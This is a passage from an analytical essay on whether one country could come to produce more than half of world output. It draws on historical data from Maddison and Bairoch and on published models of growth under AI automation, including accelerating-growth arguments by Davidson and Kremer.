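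Broadberry describes a grading system in which firm figures have a margin of error below 5%, while conjectures have a margin above 25%, averaging 40%. Even if Britain's true odds in 1700 were 40% higher or lower than Maddison's figures imply, its average differential to 1870 would still be between 0.5 and 1.0 points a year. Average differentials are more reliable over long periods because any error in the starting share is spread over more years.

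Prices are a larger source of uncertainty. Maddison values 1820 output at 1990 prices, although people in 1820 bought a very different mix of goods. He cites a study by Jan Luiten van Zanden that checked the method by comparing Java with the Netherlands in the 1820s. Van Zanden judged Maddison's relative income levels broadly correct, but direct evidence on wages, diets and height showed a narrower gap between the two.

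### What projections would have missed

By Maddison's figures, the United States produced 8.8% of world output in 1870, and its economy had grown 3.3 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's for half a century. With those numbers, the formula projects that the United States would produce more than the rest of the world combined from 1940. On that path, the American share would have been 29% by 1913, but it was 19% that year and only 27% in 1950.

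A similar projection for China in 2010, using the previous decade's growth differential of 7.1 percentage points a year, gives a crossing in 2037. It also gives China about 30% of world output at PPP by 2025, ten points more than its actual share. Projecting Britain's 1820–1870 differential gives a crossing in the 2060s, but Britain's share was lower in 1913 than in 1870.

In all three cases the arithmetic was correct, but the growth differential did not stay constant. For the United States and China, it shrank as their share of world output grew. Three cases are too few to establish a law, but they are a reason to doubt any forecast that assumes a fast-growing country will keep the differential it had when its share was small until it reaches half of world output.

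### How near any country has come to half

No country has produced half of the world's output at any date in Maddison's estimates. China came closest in the modern era, with 32.9% in 1820. It had 37% of the world's population at the time, so its income per person was slightly below the world average. The highest American share in the same tables is 27.3%, in 1950.

Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together did pass half of world output. Their combined share was 25% in 1820, 43% in 1870 and 54% in 1913. If the difference in growth rates was constant between 1870 and 1913, they crossed half around 1896. From 1820 to 1913, their economies grew an average of only 1.4 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world. However, these countries were never a single bloc, and the largest of them soon fought each other in two world wars.

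Shares of manufacturing have been higher and have changed faster. The usual source is Paul Bairoch's *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980* (The Journal of European Economic History, 1982). The estimates usually quoted from it also appear in a Macmillan textbook table, *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*.

| Share of world manufacturing | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
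|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| Britain | 1.9% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| United States | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% |

Britain's differential in manufacturing averaged 2.1 points a year from 1750 to 1880, about three times its differential in total output from 1700 to 1870. Britain's peak share of world manufacturing is uncertain. The lecture slides *World Capitalism* put its share of world industrial production at 32% in 1870, well above the figures in the table, though either peak is far below half. Maddison was also sceptical of Bairoch's work on Asia and Latin America, where he found the sources thin and often unpublished.

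Part of Britain's rise came from decline elsewhere. Crafts and Venables note, citing Bairoch, that industrial production in China and India fell in absolute terms during the nineteenth century and did not regain its 1830s level until the 1930s. If the followers' output drops by 20% while the leader's stays the same, the leader's odds (its output divided by theirs) rise by 25%.

### The American peak after 1945

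On these measures, the United States came closer to half of world manufacturing than any other country. The figure usually quoted from Bairoch for its share in 1953 is about 45%. To reach half, American manufacturing would have had to grow another 22% relative to the rest of the world's.

Some popular histories give a higher share. American Heritage puts the American share at the end of the war at "more than half the world's production", without specifying a measure. For total output, this is hard to reconcile with Maddison's 27.3% for 1950, because a fall from 50% to 27% in five years would require the rest of the world to outgrow the United States by about 20 percentage points a year. The claim is more plausible for manufacturing, or for output at market exchange rates, which could have given the United States a higher share than Maddison's constant prices do.

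Maddison's data can be used to estimate roughly how much losses elsewhere raised the American share of world output in 1950. Western Europe grew by 2.1% a year from 1870 to 1913, but by only 1.2% a year from 1913 to 1950. If it had kept growing at the earlier rate and nothing else had changed, its output in 1950 would have been 40% larger, and the American share would have been 24.7% instead of 27.3%. This estimate includes the effects of the Depression as well as both wars, but leaves out losses in Japan, China and the Soviet Union.

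By this estimate, Europe's losses explain only a small part of the American share of total output. They probably explain more of the peak in manufacturing, because bombing, occupation and shortages of materials hit factories hard. Gains from other countries' losses are also easier to reverse than gains from the leader's own growth, because a country that has lost its machines but kept its engineers and skilled workers can rebuild faster than it built the first time.

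### What ended each rise

Britain stopped growing faster than the world because other countries sped up. British growth slowed only slightly, from 2.05% a year in 1820–1870 to 1.90% in 1870–1913, while world growth more than doubled, from 0.93% to 2.11%. The United States and Germany industrialised, and between 1880 and 1900 their combined share of world manufacturing rose from 23% to 37%.

In explaining Britain's relative decline, Crafts and Venables put more weight on the size of the American market than on failings by British firms and investors. The large market let American factories produce on a larger scale and attracted suppliers to the same places. Crafts and Venables also accept that the United States developed its own technology, based on cheap raw materials and mass markets, which European countries could not readily adopt. Historians once blamed timid British firms and investors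 who sent too much money abroad, but the two report that later research has largely rejected these explanations.

The American differential ended in a similar way after 1950. The United States grew faster than before, at 3.9% a year from 1950 to 1973 compared with 2.8% from 1913 to 1950. But world growth rose from 1.8% to 4.9%, with Western Europe growing at 4.8% and Japan at 9.3%. The American share of world output therefore fell from 27% to 22%, a decline that could not be seen from domestic growth alone.

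In *The Changing Economic Balances, 1950 to 1980*, the historian Paul Kennedy attributes the worldwide boom in manufacturing to the recovery of war-damaged economies, new technology, the shift from farming to industry and the spread of industry to poorer countries. Japan's share of world manufacturing rose from 2–3% to around 10% within a generation. Agustín Bénétrix and colleagues find that 1950–1973 was also the high point of industrial catch-up, in which less industrialised countries increase their manufacturing per person faster than others.

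China's case is different because its own growth slowed, from about 10% a year in the 2000s to about half that recently. Much of its earlier growth came from adopting technology that existed elsewhere, and a country has less to gain that way as it gets richer. This can't be the whole explanation, because China's income per person is still only a third of America's. An ageing workforce and the end of a long property boom probably contributed.

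A lack of investment cannot explain the slowdown either, since China invests more than any other country. If a country keeps adding machines and buildings while its workforce stays the same or falls, one would expect high investment and a shrinking differential.

### The limit set by population

A country's share of world output equals its share of world population multiplied by its income per person relative to the world average. China's income per person rose from 18% of the world average in 1992 to 112% in 2025. This accounts for the entire rise in its share of world output, because its share of world population fell.

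The United States gained more from population than from relative income. In Maddison's data, its share of the world's people rose about sixfold between 1820 and 1950, from 1.0% to 6.0%, while its relative income rose 2.4-fold. Immigration was a large part of the population gain. Crafts and Venables cite an estimate that arrivals between 1870 and 1910 amounted to 24% of the American labour force of 1910.

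No large country could repeat that rise in population today, and without it any country would be very far from producing half of world output. With 4.3% of the world's people, the United States would need an income per person 11.6 times the world average, compared with 3.4 times now. China, with 17.5%, would need 2.9 times the average. Even if China's output per person rose to the American level while every other economy did not grow, China would produce only about 42% of world output at PPP.

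Full automation would remove this limit, and a leader's differential would then depend on how fast its machines could produce more machines.

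## Estimating how fast a fully automated economy would grow

If machines did all the work, an economy could grow as fast as it could turn its output into more machines. In one published model, that rate is 18% a year, which would double output about every four years. Other estimates range from a few tenths of a percentage point above today's growth to a doubling every year. The estimates differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much work machines will take over and how quickly factories and robots could make copies of themselves.

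### Growth when machines do everything

Let q be the output that one dollar of capital produces in a year. Today, q tends to fall when a country adds machines but not workers. Under full automation, q stays the same no matter how many machines there are, and output equals q times the capital stock.

If a country invests a share s_K of its output, and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, its capital and its output both grow at the rate

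g = s_K·q − δ

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) use a model of this kind. They assume that each year a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output and 10% of capital wears out. Households in the model choose how much to save, and at such high returns they save 56% of output. Growth is then 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18% a year, continuously compounded.

The result changes a lot with the inputs.

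| Case | Investment share | Output per dollar of capital | Wear per year | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh's inputs | 56% | 0.50 | 10% | 18% | 3.9 years |
| Slower wear | 56% | 0.50 | 5% | 23% | 3.0 years |
| Lower investment | 25% | 0.50 | 10% | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Lower investment, slower wear | 25% | 0.50 | 5% | 7.5% | 9.2 years |
| Less productive capital | 56% | 0.25 | 10% | 4% | 17 years |
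| More productive capital | 56% | 1.00 | 10% | 46% | 1.5 years |

The value of 0.25 matches the world economy today, on Davidson's estimate of four dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output. If capital stayed as productive as it is now, full automation would therefore bring growth of only 4%, even with 56% of output invested. There are reasons to expect a different value under full automation. Robots that work around the clock could raise it by getting more out of a factory, but the robots themselves would add to the capital stock, which would lower it.

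*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a technical note for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses the 18% rate as a benchmark. Latham-Proença says he has no credible estimate of q for a capital stock made up of robots, data centres, power systems, factories and mines. He chose 18% because it is a published figure for full automation, and does not present it as a measurement or a precise forecast.

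Differences in investment alone could make one automated country grow much faster than another. China invests about 1.8 times as large a share of its output as the United States. Suppose two countries both had the machines in Korinek and Suh's model. If one invested 25% of its output and the other 45%, the first would grow by 2.5% a year and the second by 12.5%. A gap this wide might not last, because in the model high returns would push the country that saves less to save more.

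### Partial automation

People may go on doing some of the work for a long time. Latham-Proença estimates growth in that case with a weighted average of growth before automation, g₀, and growth under full automation, g_full:

g + δ = (g₀ + δ)^(1−f) · (g_full + δ)^f

Here f is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines have taken over. He sets g₀ at 2%, g_full at 18% and δ at 5%. With three quarters of those tasks automated, g + δ is 7^0.25 × 23^0.75, or 17.1%. Subtracting 5% for wear leaves growth of 12.1%.

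| Remaining human tasks automated | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 2.0% | 4.4% | 7.7% | 12.1% | 15.4% | 18.0% |

Automating the first half of the tasks adds 5.7 percentage points to growth, and automating the second half adds 10.3. The second half adds more because, when fewer tasks still need people, the size of the workforce limits the rest of the economy less.

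The formula is a convenient curve between two chosen endpoints, and Latham-Proença acknowledges that it does not follow from his underlying model. He also warns that growth might not stay at 7.7% or 12.1%. As long as some tasks need people, each extra machine eventually adds less than the one before.

### A 15-year transition

An economy would take time to go from 2% growth to 18%. In Latham-Proença's model, firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. The cost of machines falls steadily, but some tasks are harder to automate than others. Firms automate a few easy tasks first, then a large middle group, then a few difficult ones, so the automated share of tasks follows an S-shaped curve.

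In his central case, the transition takes 15 years. He expects AI research and software-heavy industries to change within a few years, and he allows roughly another decade for construction, power supply, regulation and the reorganisation of firms. He is not confident in the 15-year figure and also tries transitions of 5 to 30 years.

Suppose the leader starts with 26% of world output and follows this path, while the followers get no boost from AI and keep growing at 2%. Adding up the difference in growth rates year by year gives the last two columns.

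| Year | Remaining human tasks automated | Leader's growth | Accumulated differential | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0% | 0 | 26% |
| 5 | 24% | 4.4% | 0.04 | 27% |
| 7.5 | 50% | 7.7% | 0.14 | 29% |
| 10 | 76% | 12.2% | 0.34 | 33% |
| 15 | 100% | 18.0% | 1.02 | 49% |

The leader needs an accumulated differential of 1.05 to reach half of world output. It would be just short of that when the transition ends and would reach it about two months later. Seven eighths of the gain comes in the second half of the transition, so in year 7 growth would be above 6% but the leader's share of the world economy would have hardly changed.

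Each year cut from the transition brings the crossing forward by less than a year. If the transition took five years, the leader would accumulate only 0.34 by the end of it and would then need more than four years of 18% growth, so it would overtake the rest of the world in year 10. If the transition took 30 years, the leader would overtake the rest of the world after about 23 years, before automation was complete.

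The final level of automation matters about as much. If machines took over 75% of the remaining tasks instead of all of them, the leader would accumulate 0.67 in 15 years and reach 41% of world output. If they took over 50%, it would accumulate 0.39 and reach 34%. The leader could still pass half of world output after about 19 years in the first case and 26 in the second, if growth did not fade.

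### Simulations of the whole economy

Other researchers have built models in which investment, chips and research determine the pace of automation. Their models predict different effects even for the same amount of automation.

Epoch AI, a research group, built a model called GATE in which the AI workforce grows through more chips, better chips and better algorithms. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that world growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do roughly 50–70% of those tasks. Latham-Proença's formula gives only 5% growth at 30% automation. Part of the gap arises because GATE counts tasks that AI can do, while his formula counts tasks that machines have taken over.

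Potlogea and Ho found these results too aggressive and added three obstacles to the model: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt how far automation will go, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth in the model is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks.

The default version also produced 23% growth for 2027, which its developers considered extremely unlikely. It put optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain the difference. A gap this large may mean that the model omits costs that investors can see, so its growth rates deserve less weight than its finding that large effects can come well before full automation.

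*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models three scenarios for the years to 2030. The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it and how much it raises productivity. The paper does not assign them probabilities.

| Scenario | Extra GDP by 2030 | Share of a country that starts at 26%, if only it gains |
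|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% | 26.3% |
| Substantial | 8.3% | 27.6% |
| Extreme | 32% | 31.7% |

In the model's extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. The model leaves out robots, so we can learn little from it about full automation. But it shows how growth could reach double digits before most of the effect on a country's share of world output occurs.

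*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND simulation study, projects much slower growth. It compares an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which AI agents can replace workers and researchers and copy themselves. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for 2025 to 2045, varying assumptions such as how many agents a given amount of computing can support. Growth averaged 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% with AI tools and 5.8% with agents.

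A few runs with explosive growth pull up the averages. By 2045 the economy with agents is on average 3.55 times as large as the one with tools. If the followers had only tools, that ratio would raise a leader's share of world output from 26% to just over 55%. But the median difference in growth is 2.6 points a year, which over 20 years would make the leader's economy only about 1.7 times as large as it would be with tools. Its share would then be 37%, so in a typical run the leader would still produce much less than the rest of the world combined.

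Sytsma also found that growth depends heavily on how far agents take over research. Where agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, annual growth by 2045 was at least 25 percentage points higher than in an economy without agents.

### Automated research

In estimating 18%, Korinek and Suh assume that machines never improve. If automated research kept improving them, q would rise and growth would speed up.

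In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026), Trammell and Korinek distinguish between automating production and automating research. They find that automating production would sharply raise growth under almost any standard assumptions. The effect of automating research alone is less certain, because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

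Whether research can sustain its own acceleration depends on how much faster technology advances when research effort grows, divided by how quickly further advances get harder. If capital replaced researchers but not other workers, growth would keep speeding up only if this ratio were above 1. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for the whole economy. At that ratio, automating research alone would raise long-run technological growth only from one third to one half of the population growth rate. Estimates for particular fields are much higher, at about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software.

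Progress in one field can also help others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors. Better software speeds up research on chips, for example, and higher output pays for more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive when these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which output in the model becomes infinite. Real output can't become infinite, so the result means growth would keep accelerating until some limit outside the model stopped it.

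Korinek and colleagues reach a very different result for the years to 2030. In all three of their scenarios, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity, because physical work such as running experiments holds research back. Korinek is an author of both papers. In the newer one, he and his colleagues explain that the results differ because they left out some of the feedback between research and automation, so their figure is probably too low.

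Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that many of the faster models assume every doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. This is implausible, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The author still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but these constraints could delay it, which matters for calculating dates.

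### How fast factories and robots could double

One can also estimate growth without modeling the whole economy, by calculating how long machines would take to build copies of themselves. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. To double steel output, for instance, an economy also needs more ore, electricity and furnaces, and each of those needs further inputs. The article concludes that physical output would double roughly every year under full automation, which agrees with Davidson's estimate of the doubling time of physical capital.

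A one-year doubling is equivalent to continuously compounded growth of 69% a year, almost four times Korinek and Suh's rate. Under their assumptions, a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year and 10% of capital wears out, so the economy would grow by only 40% a year even if it invested all its output. For growth of 69%, a dollar of capital would have to produce at least 79 cents a year if all output were invested, and $1.41 if 56% were. The estimates are compatible if the machines that make machines recoup their cost much faster than the average building or road. But a country's GDP includes everything else it produces, so it would grow more slowly than its robot factories until they made up most of the economy.

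*The industrial explosion*, a Forethought analysis, also considers a stage before robots replace manual workers, in which AI directs people. It guesses that workers would become about twice as productive, organisations would run about three times as well, and the number of manual workers would double. Together these gains would multiply physical output by 12, which the analysis rounds to 10. If China alone made that tenfold gain, its share of world manufacturing would rise from 30% to 81%. These figures are rough guesses, however, and making ten times as much would also take far more materials.

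Robots have so far multiplied much more slowly. According to *The industrial explosion*, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, a growth rate of 11.6% a year. Comparing that rate with a doubling every year shows how much production would have to speed up. But people built those robots to meet ordinary demand, so the rate doesn't show how fast robots could build more robots if each one replaced a worker.

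### The case for much smaller effects

Many economists expect much slower growth. Daron Acemoglu, for example, estimates that AI will raise US GDP by less than 2% over ten years, according to Potlogea and Ho. Even if other countries gained nothing, this would give the United States a growth advantage of less than 0.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would need more than 500 years to go from 26% of world output to half.

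Estimates of this size follow if AI helps with only a modest part of the economy's work. For example, if firms use AI for 5% of all work and it cuts the cost of that work by a third, the total saving is less than 2%. Most forecasters don't expect double-digit growth even if AI progresses rapidly. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about such a scenario, AI experts expected growth of roughly 5% a year in 2050, and economists and professional-level forecasters expected less.

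A more general argument is based on bottlenecks. If production needs many tasks and an abundance of one can't make up for a shortage of another, the tasks that still need people limit output. Economists measure how easily tasks can replace one another with the elasticity of substitution. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, and they note that a 2026 paper by Jones and Tonetti assumes a lower value.

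Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and machines take over tasks worth half of all output, doing unlimited amounts of them. Total output can at most double if people do no more of the other tasks than before, or quadruple if all the displaced workers move into those tasks and do them just as well. As accumulated differentials, these limits are 0.69 and 1.39. A leader that starts at 26% of world output needs 1.05, so whether it overtakes the rest of the world combined under partial automation could depend on whether displaced workers find useful work. Latham-Proença's model sets the elasticity at 1, where no such limit exists, which is one reason his growth rates for partial automation may be too high.

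Those who expect faster growth reply that bottlenecks disappear if automation continues. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over tasks quickly enough. In the past, new kinds of work have appeared as machines took over old ones, but Trammell and Korinek argue that people have a finite set of abilities, and that machines with all of those abilities could do the new jobs too.

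Customers may still prefer a human teacher, carer or performer to an equally capable machine. Latham-Proença cites an argument by the economist Alex Imas that cheaper goods would lead people to spend more of their income on such services. In that case, the human share of the economy could grow as automation advanced. If people in a country spent most of their income this way, its GDP might grow slowly despite enormous industrial capacity.

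The dispute is mostly about whether the economy will be fully automated. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) shows that standard growth models produce explosive growth in a wide range of cases once AI can replace workers and output can be reinvested in more AI. Acemoglu's estimate covers the next ten years of partial adoption, so it does not contradict a model of an economy with no human tasks left.

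### Energy, materials and construction time

Fixed supplies of land and minerals slow growth as capital accumulates. Korinek and Suh extend their model to include a resource in fixed supply, which earns 10% of all income in one example. With that share, a tenfold increase in capital reduces output per dollar of capital by about a fifth. If the country keeps investing 56% of its output, its growth falls from 16% a year to 11% by the time its capital has grown tenfold. With a resource share of 5%, growth falls from 17% to 14%. A leader that starts with 26% of world output can outgrow the rest of the world combined well before its capital has grown tenfold, because its output has to rise only 2.8-fold relative to everyone else's.

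Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' actual share of income below 5%, with no clear upward trend. They note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth. An economy growing at 18% a year would take 47 years to increase its energy use 5,000-fold. The planet's total resources are therefore unlikely to prevent a crossing, unless production needs a scarce material that has no substitute.

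Supply is a tighter limit over the next few years. Sytsma leaves energy out of his model but cites a projection that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, almost four times as much as in 2022. Robots are built in factories, which need motors, bearings and chips from other factories. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) bases its estimates of robot production on factory construction times and the supply of components, because robots can't be copied like software.

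Construction time slows growth even when nothing runs short. If a plant takes τ years to build, the capital that enters service today comes from investment made τ years ago, when the economy was smaller. The growth formula becomes

g + δ = s_K·q·e^(−gτ)

With Korinek and Suh's inputs, a two-year construction delay cuts growth from 18% to 12% a year. In an economy that would otherwise double every year, the same delay cuts growth from 69% to 32%, assuming 10% of capital wears out each year. Delays slow fast-growing economies more because the capital coming into use was funded when the economy was much smaller. Anyone who expects the economy to double in a year therefore has to assume that automated builders can finish mines, power plants and chip factories in months.

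### Growth so far

Official figures and forecasts do not yet show a takeoff. World output grew by 2.9% in 2025 at market exchange rates, according to the IMF. The Congressional Budget Office projections that Sytsma used show US growth slowing from 2.1% in 2025 to 1.8% in 2035 and 1.5% in 2045. The IMF's projections to 2030 imply that, at PPP, China will grow only about one percentage point a year faster than the rest of the world, and the United States about one point slower.

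These figures are weak evidence against a later acceleration. Korinek and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that AI use had grown rapidly but had so far had little effect on the labour market as a whole. They considered this consistent with both a modest scenario and the early years of an extreme one, because their scenarios hardly diverge before 2028. Growth in Latham-Proença's path also starts slowly and is still below 3% after two years. The official projections are better evidence of what forecasters expect, and they assume nothing close to full automation.

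### Estimates as growth differentials

The table converts annual growth rates to continuous ones before subtracting the followers' growth. Latham-Proença also models poorer economies that receive the same boost some years later, but the table leaves out that later boost. Each differential is the growth advantage the leader would have before any spillovers.

| Estimate | Leader's growth | Growth differential, points a year | What followers do |
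|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, next ten years | Less than 0.2 points above normal | Under 0.2 | Grow at the leader's normal rate |
| Sytsma, AI agents, median | 4.6% | 2.5 | Use AI only as a tool and grow 2% |
| Latham-Proença, 50% automation | 7.7% | 5.7 | Grow 2% |
| Latham-Proença, average over the 15-year transition | 8.8% | 6.8 | Grow 2% |
| Potlogea and Ho, 40% automation with obstacles | 12% | 9.4 | Grow 2% |
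| Latham-Proença, 75% automation | 12.1% | 10.1 | Grow 2% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario in 2030 | 15% | 12 | Grow 2% |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | 18% | 16 | Grow 2% |
| AI Frontiers, physical output only | Doubles every year | 67 | Grow 2% |
| Davidson and colleagues, automated research | Keeps rising | No fixed value | Grow 2% |

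## What changes when growth keeps accelerating

If growth rates rise with an economy's size, the larger of two economies grows faster even when both have the same technology, and its share of their combined output keeps rising until something stops it. Davidson's main argument in Forethought's essay relies on this effect.

### Growth that rises with size

Davidson gives every country the same equation:

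Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Here Y₀ is initial output, t is time in years, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so it doubles whenever the economy doubles in size. If growth starts at 3% a year, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2.

These shrinking doubling times add up to 33 years. At that point the equation gives infinite output, so it can describe only part of an economy's path.

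World output followed a curve of this kind for a long time. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports that annual growth first exceeded 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Then growth stopped accelerating. He argues that more output had allowed more people to live, and more people had more ideas, which raised output further, until families in richer countries began to have fewer children around 1880. Machines that replace workers could restart this loop. He concluded that growth above 30% a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

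For two economies with the same k, the equation has a simple consequence. The reciprocal of output, 1/Y, falls by k every year whatever the economy's size, so the gap between the two reciprocals never changes. If R₀ is the leader's starting odds and m is the factor by which its output has grown, then

odds = 1 + m·(R₀ − 1)

Suppose the leader initially produces 60 units and the followers 40, so the ratio of their outputs, R₀, is 1.5. By the time the leader's output has grown tenfold (m = 10) to 600 units, the followers' output has grown only 2.5-fold to 100. The ratio is then 6, and the leader's share of total output is 86%. As m increases further, that share approaches 100%.

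### A lead measured in years

Davidson also explains the effect without the equation. Suppose one economy is 50% larger than another and both follow the same growth path. At 3% growth, the smaller one needs about 14 years to reach the larger one's present size, and this 14-year gap stays the same as growth accelerates. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the larger economy is 128 times the size of the smaller one and produces more than 99% of their combined output.

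Coefficient Giving compares this to cyclists who reach a downhill stretch one after another. They stay the same number of seconds apart, but the distance between them grows.

The 14-year lead is based on steady growth of 3%. In the equation for accelerating growth, the lead is 11 years if the smaller economy is growing at 3%, or 17 years if the larger one is. The leader still ends up with at least about 98% of combined output.

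The example also requires fast growth to last. The ratio reaches 128 only when the follower starts doubling every two years, 14 years after the leader did. In those 14 years the leader's output grows 128-fold, on top of all its earlier growth.

### Isolated populations before 1500

Some historical evidence suggests that larger societies pull ahead when they have no contact with smaller ones. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) derives the same equation for population from the assumptions that more people produce more ideas and that better technology supports more people.

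Kremer tested this using the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. By 1500, the four regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. Kremer puts the chance of that at 1 in 24 if size had made no difference.

Kremer's figures also show how a majority could grow. If all four regions began with the same population density, as he assumes, the Old World started with 65% of their people, equal to its share of their land, and had 97% by 1500, 11,500 years later. However, he used a low estimate for the population of the Americas, and a figure four times as high would reduce the final share to 88%. Four regions are also a very small sample, and they differed in much besides size, including their crops and animals.

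Kremer adds that size gives a country no such advantage if technology can spread between countries, even after a very long delay. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use technology invented elsewhere. Davidson's equation therefore fits economies that are closed to each other's ideas, and any copying by lagging countries weakens its conclusion.

### Why the threshold is half

Trading partners grow more like a single economy, so which economy outgrows the rest depends on who trades with whom. Suppose the United States produces 25% of world output and five other countries produce 15% each, all with the same technology. If none of the six trade with each other, the United States outgrows each of the others, and it passes the five combined once its output has grown sixfold.

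If the other five trade as one economy, they start out three times the size of the United States and grow three times as fast. By the time their output has quadrupled, American output has risen by only a third, and the American share has fallen to 10%. A country can be sure that no such coalition will outgrow it only if it produces more than half of world output.

Davidson considers whether the United States could instead pass half by striking favourable deals with individual members of the bloc. He doubts it, because a country whose share would shrink towards zero without trade has little bargaining power. He also notes that the United States has not gained a majority through trade in the past hundred years.

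The threshold is exactly half only if size raises growth equally on both sides. Biologists use similar equations for molecules that make the enzymes needed to copy them. *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators* shows that when two types of these molecules compete, the one that starts above a tipping point wins. A type that has taken over can keep out even a more efficient rival.

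Applied to economies, the leader grows faster than the followers when its share exceeds

k_followers / (k_leader + k_followers)

If the leader gets twice as much growth from a given size as the followers do, the threshold falls from a half to a third of world output. A country with 26% would need about 2.8 times as much growth from a given size, and a country with 19.6% would need 4.1 times as much.

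A country that automates first might have such an advantage for a while, which would let it pull ahead even if it started with less than half of world output. But its share would need to pass half before the advantage ended. If the followers gained the same technology when the leader had 48%, and then traded as one economy, they would outgrow the leader.

### From 52% to 99%

A leader with just over half of world output grows only slightly faster than everyone else. Suppose it has 52% of world output and grows at 3% a year, while the followers trade as one economy and have the same technology. The followers then grow at 2.8%.

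| Leader's share | Growth in its output since the start | Year | Doubling time at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | None | 0 | 23 years |
| 60% | 6-fold | 28 | 4 years |
| 75% | 24-fold | 32 | 1 year |
| 90% | 96-fold | 33.0 | 3 months |
| 99% | 1,176-fold | 33.3 | 1 week |

A higher starting growth rate would make these dates earlier, but the leader's output would still have to grow 1,176-fold to reach 99%. If the growth rate rose only with the square root of size, the leader's output would have to grow about 48,000-fold. In Kremer's historical estimates, the population growth rate rises roughly in proportion to population or somewhat faster, so the square-root assumption is probably too pessimistic if the same pattern applies to machines.

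While the leader's output grows 1,176-fold, the followers' output grows about 13-fold, and world output grows more than 600-fold. Energy supply could limit growth on that scale. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* describes a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy in which energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold a century. Within 350 years, energy use would be roughly 3,000 times higher, and people would have to cover all the Earth's land with solar panels to meet it. If energy use rose in step with output, a 600-fold increase would require panels on at least a fifth of the Earth's land, and the United States and China each have less than a tenth.

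Using that much energy also produces heat. If energy use kept growing at Murphy's rate, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, according to UC San Diego Today's *Outer limits diminishing resources*. Murphy used this to show that such growth can't continue, not as a forecast. Hein and Rudelle (2020) argue in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* that energy and heat limit the size of the world economy even after it stops adding carbon to the air.

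Many economists reply that output can keep growing without using more energy. This is more plausible for software and films than for machines that build more machines, because building machines takes energy and materials.

Limits on how fast an economy can grow could matter sooner than limits on how large it can get. A solar panel takes time to generate as much energy as was used to make it. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* says that an economy running on such panels can't grow faster than this energy payback time allows, even if everything else is free. If the payback time is one year, growth can't exceed 100% a year, continuously compounded, so the economy can double about every eight months at most. *The industrial explosion* argues that machines could get faster by getting smaller, since bacteria copy themselves faster than larger organisms, but it also predicts that production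 will eventually reach a maximum speed.

A maximum growth rate limits the leader's final share. In the example, the leader's 52% share puts it 2.8 years ahead of the rest of the world. If both sides eventually reach the same fastest doubling time of T years, the leader's output will end up 2^(2.8/T) times that of the rest of the world.

| Fastest doubling time | Leader's final share | Growth in its output by then |
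|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 62% | 9-fold |
| 1 year | 87% | 160-fold |
| 6 months | 98% | 2,200-fold |
| 5 months | 99% | 5,600-fold |

If output never doubles faster than once a year, a leader that starts with 52% of world output ends with a large majority, but the followers still produce about an eighth.

Davidson accepts that growth would eventually stop at the limits of technology and that other countries would then catch up. He thinks a leader could prevent them from catching up by using its temporary lead to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed 90% of the solar system while it produced 90% of world output could make its lead permanent.

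### Britain's rise as a guide

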